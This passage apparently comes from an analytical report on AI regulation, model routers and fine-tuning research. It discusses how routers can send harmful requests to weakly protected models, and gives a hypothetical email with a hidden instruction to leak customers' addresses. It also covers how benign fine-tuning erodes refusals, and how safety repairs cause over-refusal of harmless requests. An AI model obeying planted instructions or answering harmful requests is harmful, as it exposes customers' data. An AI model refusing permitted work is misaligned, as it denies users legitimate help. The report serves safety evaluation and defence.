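Developers of models with "systemic risk", even open-weight ones, must also evaluate how their models behave, including by attacking them, and reduce any serious risks they find. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of this number is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, an older open-weight model, this gives 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or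 about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. Larger recent models may well be above it, and the Commission can also designate models below it. If an efficient model is below the threshold and hasn't been designated, its developer can sell it cheaply across Europe with no duty under these rules to test its behaviour.

A firm that fine-tunes a model can legally become a developer. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model, and a firm that crosses it takes on a developer's duties only for its own modification. Few firms will come close. Training compute for a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, and the retailer's 50,000 sorted emails contain about 15 million tokens if each has 300. The retailer would need about 330,000 times as many tokens to reach a third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute. Anysphere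 could be closer, since Moonshot's statement describes continued pretraining and a large amount of reinforcement learning on top of Kimi.

This threshold depends only on how much training a firm does, so a short fine-tune that removed most of a model's refusals would fall far below it.

A firm that switches models without training either one hasn't modified them, so its duties depend mainly on what it uses the new model for. For high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, the Act will require suppliers to make the whole system accurate, robust and secure, including against inputs designed to make it fail. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the first of these duties to December 2027. From then on, a supplier that substantially changes a high-risk system will have to repeat its assessment, unless it planned for the change in the original one. Replacing the model could easily count as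 a substantial change, and choosing an open-weight model wouldn't exempt the supplier.

That is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a new safety check after a firm switches models. The furniture retailer's email sorter isn't a high-risk system, so the retailer could replace its model every week without the Act requiring any tests.

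## Experiments on routers that choose models by cost and quality

With a router, the retailer could change models from one email to the next. AT&T credits a router with much of its saving. Researchers have tested routers on tens of thousands of prompts, including harmful ones, so there is some experimental evidence on how routing affects safety.

### How a router decides

Before any model answers, a router predicts how good each model's answer would be and what it would cost. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MultiTurnRoute*, give a common version of the rule, which is to choose the model with the highest value of

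(1 − λ)Q − λC

Here Q is the predicted quality, C is the predicted cost, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that the operator sets. At λ = 0 the router ignores cost, and at λ = 1 it ignores quality.

Suppose the retailer's router chooses between a small open-weight model and a large closed one, with λ = 0.2. Costs are scaled so that the large model costs 1 and the small one 0.05. All the figures are invented.

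| Email | Small model: Q | Small model: score | Large model: Q | Large model: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is my sofa?" | 0.94 | 0.742 | 0.97 | 0.576 |
| A dispute over three orders and a warranty | 0.55 | 0.430 | 0.90 | 0.520 |

The small model scores 0.8 × 0.94 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.742 on the sofa email. The router sends that email to the small model and the dispute to the large one. At this setting, the router chooses the large model only if its predicted quality is at least 0.24 higher than the small model's.

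Router developers usually get Q by giving many past prompts to every model, grading the answers and training a small predictor on the grades. Some instead train it on people's votes between pairs of answers. Q therefore reflects only what the graders or voters rewarded. Suppose a third email contains a question about where a sofa is and a hidden instruction to send out ten customers' addresses. Because the email is short and easy, the router may well predict 0.94 again and choose the small model, even if that model follows hidden instructions far more often than the large one. A firm has the same selection problem when it picks the cheapest model that passes its eval, but with a router the problem arises with every message.

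The cost C also depends on which model already has the conversation in its cache. Xue and colleagues built a router that takes both the cache and the earlier conversation into account. It matched the strongest model's quality while costing up to 20.3% less than the best competing router.

### What commercial routers let a buyer control

Microsoft's router uses a slightly different rule. In its default mode, according to Microsoft, it picks the most cost-effective model among those whose predicted quality is within roughly 1–2% of the best model for that prompt. A cost-saving mode widens the band to roughly 5–6%, and a quality mode ignores cost.

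The router's pool has included open-weight models from DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI alongside closed GPT and Claude models. A firm that accepts the default settings can therefore send some requests to an open-weight model that nobody there chose. When an agent relies on the tools in Microsoft's agent service, however, the router uses only OpenAI's models.

The default pool also changes over time. InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) reports that in August Microsoft added Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family and removed four older models, including DeepSeek-V3.1. Customers on the default settings got the new pool automatically. InfoQ quotes Christos Panagiotidis, a cloud engineer, who warned that "API stability and behavioral stability are different things". For example, a new model can change how often an application refuses requests without changing the format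 of its answers.

A buyer can avoid this by restricting the router to a subset of models. New models join the subset only if the buyer adds them. Microsoft recommends using the subset as a "compliance gate" and having the security team approve its models. The buyer can also set one content filter for everything passing through the router. This system-level safeguard applies whichever model the router picks, but model-level safeguards still vary from request to request.

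Microsoft also advises customers to compare the router with their current model before relying on it, using at least 100 prompts from their own work. The comparison covers quality, cost and response time, and a judge model grades the answers for accuracy, completeness, clarity and helpfulness. A customer could follow this advice exactly without testing any harmful requests or hidden instructions.

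OpenRouter's Auto Router rates each request on eleven aspects. Those OpenRouter names include the kind of task, its difficulty and whether speed matters, and none of the named aspects concerns safety. The router then weighs the rating against live prices, cached text and benchmark results. Buyers can list allowed and excluded models, and an organisation can stop individual requests from overriding its lists. Buyers can also turn on a filter that checks for common hijacking phrases before OpenRouter forwards a request. Because the filter matches patterns, an attacker may get past it with new wording.

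Amazon's router is much more limited. AWS's *Understanding intelligent prompt routing in Amazon Bedrock* explains that the buyer chooses two models from the same family, such as two Claude models, and sets how much better one must be before the router picks it over the other. The router can save money, but it can't move work from a closed developer to an open-weight one. It also can't use performance data from the buyer's application, so the 300 labelled emails would help the retailer choose the two models but wouldn't improve the routing between them.

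LiteLLM's *Auto Router [Add-on]* reports that one deployment saved 51.1%, or $12,249, over four months and 272,876 requests, which is about 4.5 cents per request. This is the vendor's own figure and covers only money. In its sample settings for another router, LiteLLM gives quality a weight of 0.7 and advises buyers to raise it if users complain about quality.

None of these companies documents a setting that restricts the router to models that resist, say, 95% of hijacking attempts. A buyer who wants this restriction has to test the models separately and make a list of allowed models from the results.

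Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose building the condition into the routing. For failures that have a price, such as a mistaken refund, they would subtract the expected cost from the value of the work. For severe failures with no agreed price, such as disclosing sensitive personal data, they would set a maximum probability that could not be exceeded regardless of the savings. This division is sensible, but the limits may be hard to check. If the retailer allowed one leak per 100,000 requests, it would need about 300,000 representative test requests without a leak to be 95% confident that a system met the limit.

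### Harmful requests sent to the weaker model

*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, April 2025) tested where five routers sent harmful requests. Three were open-source and had learned from people's preferences. Their training data included 120,000 synthetic examples and 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. For the safety test, each of the three chose between GPT-4o, then a strong closed model, and Mistral-7B, a small open-weight one. The other two were Amazon's routers, one choosing between two Llama models and the other between two Claude models.

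The study used 50 harmful requests from a public collection, along with many easy programming and mathematics questions that a weak model could answer as well as a strong one.

| Router | Harmful requests sent to the stronger model | Simple coding tasks sent to the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (open-source) | 4% | 100% |
| BERT-based (open-source) | 8% | 100% |
| Llama-based (open-source) | 48% | 92% |
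| Amazon, Llama models | 69.3% | 32% |
| Amazon, Claude models | 10% | 30% |

The router based on BERT, a small 2018 language model that developers often use to classify text, sent every simple coding task to the more expensive GPT-4o and 92% of the harmful requests to Mistral-7B. Mistral complied with all of the harmful requests, while GPT-4o complied with none of the plainly worded ones. Routing would therefore have produced harmful answers to about 92% of the plainly worded requests, compared with 0% if GPT-4o had handled everything and about 50% if the router had chosen between the two models at random.

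These routers seem to have learned to choose a model by a question's subject rather than its difficulty. When Kassem and colleagues added mathematics or programming keywords to questions about other subjects, an average of 98% of routing decisions flipped. The training data may also explain why the routers sent harmful requests to the weak model, since most of those requests closely resembled training examples. One possible reason is that people voting on answers often prefer help to a refusal, which would teach a router that the stronger and more careful model isn't worth its price. The study didn't test this explanation.

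Sending a harmful request to a cheaper model isn't dangerous if that model also refuses it. Amazon's Claude router sent 90% of the harmful requests to the smaller Claude model. That model may have refused most of them, but Kassem and colleagues didn't report its answers. The harm in the GPT-4o experiment depended on pairing a well-protected model with one that had almost no protection. All of these models are now old, and 50 requests is a small sample. But the study shows how a router can save money and also direct attackers to the model least able to refuse them, without anyone intending it.

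### Different winners for tasks and security

By October 2026, researchers had much larger tests. In *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 38,869 queries and used it to train and test a router called SCRouter. Of these queries, 19,882 measure utility, meaning correct and useful answers to questions in mathematics, science and other subjects, and the other 18,987 measure security.

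The benchmark's pool has 12 open-weight models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues ran every query through every model under 12 token budgets. For eleven of the budgets, they told the model to keep its answer within a set limit, ranging from 10 to 4,000 tokens. For the twelfth, the default, they gave no such instruction. This produced 144 combinations per query and, with a further test set, about 6 million scored answers.

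The best models for utility were often not the best for security. Foundation-Sec-8B, which Cisco built for security work, came first of the 12 on security and ninth on utility. Qwen3.5-27B came fourth on utility and ninth on security. A firm that used task scores to choose between these two would pick the Qwen model, despite its lower security ranking.

"Security" is defined very broadly here, though. It includes refusing harmful requests, protecting personal data, resisting planted instructions, avoiding stereotypes, judging moral questions and correctly predicting people's incomes in a fairness test. A low security rank could therefore come partly from poor income predictions. The retailer would care most about resistance to planted instructions, but only 1,500 of the security queries test jailbreaks or hijacking.

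Response length also affected utility and security. Qwen3-Coder-30B's utility rose from 10.4% to 79.4% as its budget grew to about 4,000 tokens, but its security peaked at 120 tokens, where its utility was 40.5%. A safe response to a harmful request can be one sentence long, while a mathematics problem may need several pages of work. A router can therefore save money on responses to harmful requests by limiting their length, without making them less safe.

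SCRouter makes separate predictions of utility and security for each combination of model and budget. A small classifier also estimates w, the probability that the query is a security query. The router then calculates quality as

Q = (1 − w) × predicted utility + w × predicted security

and balances Q against cost in the same way as before. In the sofa email with the hidden instruction, suppose the small model's predicted utility is 0.94 and its predicted security 0.30, while the large model's are 0.97 and 0.90. With λ still at 0.2, if the classifier puts w at 0.8, the small model scores 0.33 and the large one 0.53, so the large model gets the email. If the classifier misses the attack and puts w at 0.1, the small model wins by 0.69 to 0.57. The security predictions are the same in both cases, so the result depends on whether the classifier recognises the attack.

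### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar attacks

Zhang and colleagues compare routers by oracle gap recovery. The oracle is a hypothetical router that always makes the best choice because it has every answer's score in advance. If random choices averaged 60 points, the oracle 90 and a real router 75, the router would have recovered 50% of the gap between random choice and the oracle. Zhang and colleagues calculate this recovery across a range of costs. A router that does worse than random choice gets a negative score. A security score of 72 therefore means that the router recovered 72% of the gap, not that 72% of the answers were safe.

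The in-domain test used queries from the same sources as the training data, and the out-of-domain test used 2,753 queries from nine other sources.

| Router | Utility, in-domain | Security, in-domain | Utility, out-of-domain | Security, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRouter (large version) | 52.9 | 72.0 | 49.6 | 47.3 |
| SCRouter (medium version) | 52.9 | 70.9 | 50.7 | 49.8 |
| R2-Router | 49.4 | 39.1 | 32.5 | 0.3 |
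| RADAR (linear) | 44.9 | 27.4 | 38.3 | 19.9 |
| CARROT-KNN | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.1 | 1.2 |
| MIRT | 32.4 | 17.6 | 25.8 | −15.4 |

R2-Router, the best of the older routers overall, was nearly as good as SCRouter on familiar utility queries but far behind on security. On unfamiliar security queries it did no better than random choice, and MIRT did worse. The older routers' performance on utility queries fell much less, so a buyer who checked only task performance would have missed most of the decline.

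Predicting utility and security separately seems to explain much of SCRouter's lead. When Zhang and colleagues merged the two predictors into one, SCRouter's overall in-domain score fell from 60.9 to 49.9, close to R2-Router's 48.0. A single predictor tends to learn the utility scores, which are more common, and predict security less well as a result.

SCRouter also performed worse on unfamiliar attacks. Its classifier recognised 99.6% of security queries from familiar sources but only 74.2% from new ones, so it treated about a quarter of the new ones much like ordinary questions. Zhang and colleagues say the router does not guarantee safety.

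### When one well-chosen model does as well

A score of 47 is far better than random choice, but few firms choose models at random. The realistic alternative to a safety router is to test the available models, pick a good one and send it every request. *False Floors*, by Bhatti and Vaddina, also from October 2026, examined whether routing beats this approach.

They used published answers from 44 models to 393 harmful requests in seven categories, and counted an answer as harmful if either of two judge models classified it that way. They trained their routers on some categories and tested them on others, since a safety router has to deal with attacks unlike those in its training data. They also chose the best single model twice, once using only the training categories, as a real company would have to, and once using the test results, which gives the single model an advantage no company could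 have.

| Models to choose from | Harmful answers: single model chosen from training data | Harmful answers: router | Harmful answers: single model chosen with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.0% | 22.3% | 18.7% |
| 3 | 19.5% | 18.1% | 12.8% |
| 5 | 16.2% | 13.9% | 6.5% |
| 44 | 11.3% | 8.2% | 0.0% |

These are averages over many groups of models, except in the last row, which uses all 44. The router scored up to three percentage points higher than the single model a company could really have chosen, but the median difference was zero at every pool size. Almost all of the average gain came from picking a better single model for the whole test category, not from matching requests to models. This accounted for 98.2% of the gain with two models to choose from, and all of it with larger pools.

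When the test requests came from the same categories as the training requests, the router beat even the single model chosen with hindsight, by 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points. A firm whose harmful requests rarely change could benefit from routing.

The strength of the evidence varies between datasets. Bhatti and Vaddina measured how much worse a single model does when a company has to choose it without hindsight. The difference was large on only one of seven collections of safety tests, the one in the table. They also tested AgentDojo, the benchmark of agents facing planted attacks. There, even a perfect router that chose a model before the agent started work would have reduced harm by at most two percentage points, because one model was already nearly perfect. A router might help more with a pool of models that have different weaknesses.

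Choosing a single model by its harm score alone can lead to more refusals of harmless requests. The lowest-harm model of the 44 refused them at 1.62 times the median rate. If the median model refused 5% of harmless requests, this one would refuse about 8%, and the retailer's customers would notice. Which model looked safest also depended on which of the two judge models graded the answers.

The SCRouter results are compatible with these findings because the two studies use different baselines. Random choice scores zero on oracle gap recovery, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how one well-chosen model would score on that metric. SCRouter also has to separate ordinary questions from attacks, while Bhatti and Vaddina's main test contains only harmful requests. Sending every suspicious request to Foundation-Sec-8B and everything else to a better general model might achieve much of SCRouter's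 gain, but neither study tested that.

### From benchmarks to a company's traffic

Almost half of the queries in the SCRouter benchmark are security queries, a far higher share than a furniture retailer is likely to get. Suppose ten of every 10,000 emails to the retailer contain an attack, and SCRouter's classifier is as accurate on them as it was on unfamiliar sources, where it correctly identified 86.7% of utility queries. It would catch about seven of the ten attacks, but it would also mistake about 1,330 ordinary emails for attacks. SCRouter would then choose models for those emails largely on security, which could mean worse answers or higher costs. The retailer couldn't see this problem in the benchmark's overall score, because security queries make up so much of the total.

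The benchmark queries are also single messages, but Xue and colleagues note that 41% of the million real conversations in the WildChat dataset have several turns. A user may start with a harmless question and ask for something dangerous ten messages later. OpenRouter's router avoids changing models within a conversation unless the gain is worth the cost of rereading the history, so the model it chose for the harmless question may also answer the dangerous one. A similar problem arises with agents when the router chooses a model at the start of a job, before the agent reads the attacker's email.

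These experiments also provide little evidence of how often routing moves work from closed models to open-weight ones. All 12 models in the SCRouter pool are open-weight, and none has more than 70 billion parameters. Kassem and colleagues paired a closed model with an open-weight one, but they picked the pair themselves. Neither study tested the versions of Microsoft's and OpenRouter's routers that firms use now, with the filters and restricted pools that some buyers add.

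A company's own logs would be better evidence. Microsoft, OpenRouter and AWS all report which model answered each request, so a firm could measure the share of its requests that went to open-weight models and check whether it rose after the pool changed. Counting the attacks each model received would be harder, because the firm would first have to find them among its ordinary messages.

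## Experiments on fine-tuning and lost safety behaviour

A firm might fine-tune a cheap open-weight model that falls just short of the score the firm requires on its task eval. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and usually raises the score, but it can also make the model more willing to answer harmful requests, even when none of the training examples is harmful.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight one, on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. Both models gave more harmful answers on average after fine-tuning, according to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025). A firm can therefore run into this problem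 without leaving its closed supplier, if that supplier offers fine-tuning.

### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

Suppose the furniture retailer fine-tunes a model on thousands of old emails and its staff's replies. For each email, the training software calculates how likely the model was to produce the staff's reply, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that reply more likely. It never checks whether the model still refuses to explain how to break into a warehouse. Many of the weights that shape a reply about a broken chair also shape a refusal, so an adjustment that improves the reply can weaken the refusal. Later examples won't correct the damage unless some of them contain refusals.

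Most of the experiments below use LoRA, a cheap method that freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, to add to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here r is the width of the thin matrices and α scales the change. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while B and A with r = 16 together contain about 131,000. But multiplying B by A gives a full-size matrix, so training these few numbers can alter any weight in W and doesn't confine the change to the task.

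Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed the weights of Qwen3-8B as it trained on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly. They first worked out a harmful direction, which points from the original weights towards those of a deliberately unsafe copy, and a safe direction, which points towards a copy with extra safety training. At each step of the harmless training they calculated

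p = Δθ · v

where Δθ is the total change in the weights so far and v is one of the two directions, scaled to length 1. In a model with only two weights, a change of (3, 4) and a harmful direction of (1, 0) would give p = 3, so the model would have moved three units in the harmful direction.

The harmless training moved Qwen3-8B steadily in the harmful direction and hardly at all in the safe one. At first, its safety score slipped only from about 5 to 4 as p rose from 0 to 6. The score then dropped sharply to below 1, even though the movement had slowed.

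This is good evidence that the weights moved in a harmful direction, but it doesn't fully explain why. The unsafe copy and the harmless fine-tune both learned by imitating written answers, while the safe copy learned from comparisons between answers. Some of the movement the first two share could come from the training method or from learning to answer every request.

The direction of a change to a model's weights seems to matter more than its size. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual open-weight model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless instructions. In one run, an automatic judge flagged 14.1 percentage points more of the model's Korean answers to harmful requests than before. Random changes of the same size to the original weights moved the rate by only 0.3 points. Halving the length of training raised the rate by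 21 points, though that was also a single run.

Researchers disagree about where a model's safety behaviour lies. Some think that refusals depend on a small, separate part of the weights, which task training overwrites. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, point out that other work contests this, finding that changes for safety and changes for ability can't be cleanly separated. If the two are separate, a firm can restore safety without affecting ability, but if they overlap, a repair may also lower the task score.

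Another theory is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model generates each token based on the ones before it, so an answer that opens with "I can't" tends to continue as a refusal, and a small change to the opening can change the rest of the answer. A third theory is that models easily revert towards the behaviour learned in their original training, which used far more data than the safety training that followed. These theories could all be partly true.

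Fraser and colleagues tested whether the process of fine-tuning is enough to cause the loss of safety. They had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, then trained it on its own answers. The resulting model was far less harmful than one trained on the datasets' original answers. After one pass through its own Dolly answers, the model was slightly safer than before fine-tuning, but by the end of training it was slightly less safe. The process of fine-tuning therefore can't explain most of the loss, and something in the original answers that was new to the model must matter. The test doesn't separate the effect of new facts from that of a new style or format.

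### How much safety the models lost

In their main experiment, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 examples from each collection, using versions without safety-related questions. They trained each model on each collection five times, changing only the random seed, a number that controls the chance elements of training. They then gave every model 440 unsafe requests. In every combination of model and collection, fine-tuning substantially increased the share of requests that the model fulfilled. The share also varied considerably with the seed. After four passes through Dolly, Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. A firm that fine-tunes a model once and tests it once could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of its data.

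Seth and colleagues compared more kinds of training data. They fine-tuned four open-weight models for one pass and measured how often each refused harmful requests, averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
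| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

The changes are in percentage points. Refusal rates fell in 15 of the 16 cases, but the size of the drop varied widely between models trained on the same kind of data. Training on code left Qwen3-4B almost unchanged but cut Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate to 13.6%. Training on maths reduced refusals the least overall, although earlier work that Fraser and colleagues cite found mathematical formats among the most harmful. A firm therefore can't safely use the subject of its training data to predict how far refusals will fall.

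These results come from single runs by a company that makes a repair tool. They also varied by benchmark. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in one benchmark and 22.1% in another, so a firm that used only one of them could have concluded either that the model refused most requests or that it didn't.

Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, found much smaller losses. He adapted three models of 1–2.6 billion parameters to healthcare, law and finance, and gave them 200 harmful requests. TinyLlama refused none of the requests even before adaptation, so its refusals couldn't fall. The other two models answered more of them after 11 of 12 adaptations, but the share they answered rose by only 3.3 points on average. Healthcare training had the largest effect, raising Gemma-2 2B's rate from 1.5% to 11.8%. Legal training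 changed Llama 3.2 1B's rate by less than two points, whereas in Seth and colleagues' experiment the 3B version's refusal rate fell by 35.9 points after legal training. The two experiments also used different training data and tests, so the reason for the gap isn't clear.

An earlier version of Paramkusham's paper reported a rate of 70.2% for the same Llama model after legal training. That figure was too high because the scoring software looked for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, and the model often wrote a curly one. After Paramkusham corrected the software, the rate for the same answers fell to 10.2%.

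Results are more mixed for specialist models from outside the laboratory. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, had models plan the actions of a simulated hospital robot and gave them 270 harmful instructions, such as to give one patient another's medicine. They compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models broke medical ethics less often than their counterparts. On average, the medical models did better by 3.4 points, but this difference could easily be chance.

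The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. In the MedGemma family, the 4-billion-parameter model was less safe and the 27-billion-parameter model was safer. Specialist training doesn't always harm safety. But each developer chose its own data and methods, so a firm can't learn from the comparison how to repeat UltraMedical's result.

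Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited public models derived from Llama-3.2-1B. Eight of them scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's instruction-tuned version. That average is weak evidence about harmless fine-tuning, because the eight include a model whose developers deliberately removed its refusals and the base model, which had no instruction tuning. Another of the eight, Vikhr-Instruct, scored 6.2 points higher than Meta's version. A firm that downloads someone else's fine-tune needs to test that exact model, because the parent model is a poor guide to its safety.

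### A better summariser with more unsafe answers

Nikkumbh and colleagues provide the clearest example of a task score rising while safety falls. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global to summarise news articles in one sentence, using 400 articles in each of three languages: English, Korean and Chinese. They trained with three seeds and tested the resulting models on 300 other articles.

They scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of characters that appears in the same order in the model's summary and a human one. If that sequence has m characters and the summaries have a and b characters, the usual score is 2m/(a + b), multiplied by 100. The fine-tuned models averaged about 39.4, up from 31.2 for the original, a gain of 8.18 points before rounding.

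The models also responded to 291 harmful requests in each language. The automatic judge, Qwen3Guard, flagged 14 (4.8%) of the original model's Korean answers and an average of 27 (9.3%) after fine-tuning, a rise of 4.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 7.2). There was no clear change in English. A company that checked only its summaries would have seen a large improvement, and an extra safety test in English probably wouldn't have changed its assessment.

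Part of the task gain came from shorter summaries, whose average length fell from 150 characters to about 70, closer to that of the human ones. Suppose a human summary has 80 characters. A 150-character summary that matches 40 of them scores 2 × 40/(150 + 80), or about 35 out of 100. A 70-character summary that matches only 35 scores about 47. The fine-tuned model did get better at writing one-sentence summaries, but its score on general tasks fell by 0.45 on a seven-point scale.

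The safety figure is also uncertain, because nobody has read the summarisation models' answers to the harmful requests. Nikkumbh and colleagues did have people read answers from the model they trained on 1,800 instructions, without telling them which answers came from the fine-tuned version. The judge had counted a rise of 14.1 points in unsafe Korean answers. Three native speakers from outside the team found rises of 6.0, 10.4 and 9.6 points, roughly 40–75% as large. One author also read some of the answers and found no clear rise.

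If the same discount applied to the summarisation model, the true rise would be about two or three points, but the summarisation figure may be less inflated. After the instruction training, the judge also flagged 5.5 points more of the Korean answers to harmless prompts, which suggests that it was partly reacting to a change in style. After the summarisation training, its flags on harmless Korean prompts didn't rise. Only human readers could settle whether the discount should be smaller for the summarisation model.

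A firm's model can also become less safe in a language the firm never trained it on. When Nikkumbh and colleagues left all Korean examples out of the instruction training, the judge still flagged about 18% of Korean answers, compared with 5.2% before training. When they repeated the main instruction experiment on IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, the judge again flagged a much larger share of Korean answers after training, but only two of the four human readers detected the rise.

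### Repairs during and after training

The simplest repair is to add refusals to the training data. Nikkumbh and colleagues collected 47 refusals that the original Tiny Aya model had written and added five copies of each, which they called mixing. They also tried SafeGrad, which removes the part of each task update that conflicts with an update that would preserve refusals. The table gives averages over three summarisation runs.

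| Model | ROUGE-L | Korean answers flagged | General task score (1–7) | Refusals of harmless English prompts, change from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.2 | 4.8% | 6.29 | — |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 39.4 | 9.3% | 5.85 | about +2 points |
| Fine-tuned with SafeGrad | 39.3 | 7.0% | 6.14 | +4.8 points |
| Fine-tuned with mixing | 40.0 | 3.7% | 6.12 | +9.5 points |

Mixing removed the measured safety loss without lowering the summarisation score, but it caused over-refusal. SafeGrad caused less over-refusal, but its effect on the Korean answers was too small to distinguish from chance in this experiment. In the instruction experiment, where the original damage was larger, SafeGrad lowered the flagged rate by 8.4 points compared with no repair, and mixing lowered it slightly further. Nobody read the repaired models' answers. The 47 refusals came from the same collection as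 the test requests, though from different prompts, so mixing may do worse on unfamiliar requests.

Adding the wrong safety data during fine-tuning can make models answer more harmful requests. Paramkusham mixed in up to 5,000 answers from a well-known dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The two models that had initially refused most harmful requests then answered, on average, 9.6 percentage points more of them than after ordinary fine-tuning. In finance, three Gemma-2 2B runs that differed only in their random seed answered 2%, 15% and 69.5% of the harmful requests.

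Most of the added answers were helpful ones rather than refusals, which probably explains much of the damage. Training Gemma on such answers alone raised its rate from 1.5% to 24.5%. The runs with added safety data also used more law and finance task data, so they don't isolate the safety data's effect. Still, a firm that buys a "safety" dataset should check whether it contains refusals.

Other methods repair a model after training. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between doctors and patients. Its refusal rate on one benchmark fell from 87% to 57.5%, while its accuracy on medical exam questions barely changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%. They then used SafeMerge, which blends selected layers of the fine-tuned model with those of a safer version. It took about four seconds and raised the refusal rate to 72% and accuracy to 53.1%. A cruder merge at full strength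 reduced refusals to 13.5% and accuracy to 20.7%.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a method called SPECTRA in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. It starts from a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones in the original model, then strengthens that pattern in the fine-tuned model's weights, mainly for inputs that resemble harmful ones. They tested it on five public medical, legal and financial models.

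| Fine-tuned model | Harmful answers in its own field, before and after repair | Task scores after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 28.8% → 11.6% | Unchanged on two tests |
| Llama 2, legal | 17.0% → 6.5% | Up 1 point on one test, down about 2 on another |
| Llama 2, financial | 8.5% → 7.1% | Up 3.3 points |
| Gemma 2, medical | 20.0% → 5.4% | Unchanged on two tests |
| Gemma 2, financial | 71.8% → 7.0% | Down 1.3 points |

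The financial Gemma model gained the most safety but lost five points on a test of general reading comprehension. SPECTRA raised that model's refusals of harmless requests by 1.3 points and changed them by less than one point in the other four models. In the same comparison, SafeMerge raised refusals of harmless requests by 11 to 19 points. Seth and colleagues' medical results cover harmful requests and exam questions, so they wouldn't show such an increase. Chhabra and colleagues tuned their method separately for each model, and a firm would need to do the same.

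Han and Takahashi's repair is easier to reuse. It extracts a safety direction once from the original model and adds it to any fine-tune of that model as a small, removable file. Across their Llama fine-tunes, the safety score rose by about 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 that the models had lost on average, with little change in over-refusal or general ability. The trade-off between safety and usefulness was sharper for their Qwen fine-tunes.

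Telling a model to behave responsibly has much less effect. Nakao and Takemoto added reminders to do so to the instructions of the 17 models that had violated medical ethics most often, and the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminders, one small MedGemma model also refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7%, which would make it useless as a care robot.

### Larger models, agents and live products

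Most of the models in these experiments have between one and nine billion parameters, but some firms customise much larger ones, as Anysphere did with Kimi K2.5. The evidence on how size affects the loss of refusals is mixed. Llama-3.1-8B lost fewer refusals than the 3B model after training on code, but more after medical training. Evidence from companies is scarcer, though Thomson Reuters has published scores for each stage of its retraining.

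The tests are also mostly single, openly harmful requests, so they give little evidence on whether fine-tuning makes an agent easier to hijack. Nakao and Takemoto's robot is the closest to an agent, but its harmful instructions come openly from the user. Han and Takahashi include 251 tests of planted instructions but combine them with four other tests into one safety score.

None of these experiments followed a model in live use, either. Failing to refuse isn't necessarily harmful, since a small model may give a useless or off-topic answer. A standard set of harmful requests can also miss the harm that a particular product is most likely to cause.

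Seth and colleagues give an example of the second problem. They fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its score for decision quality rose from 0.341 to 0.524. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, which a firm might reasonably accept. But on prompts that pushed it to break fair-lending rules, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of responses that used traits such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 24 prompts, in which case the model refused two fewer prompts but gave seven more biased justifications.

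Repairing the model's weights and then adjusting its internal activity while it ran raised decision quality to 0.622 and general refusals to 97.5%. Fair-lending refusals returned to 8.3%. The model still gave biased justifications in 83.3% of its responses, more often than before fine-tuning.

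## Technical reports on retrained open models: Thomson Reuters and Harvey

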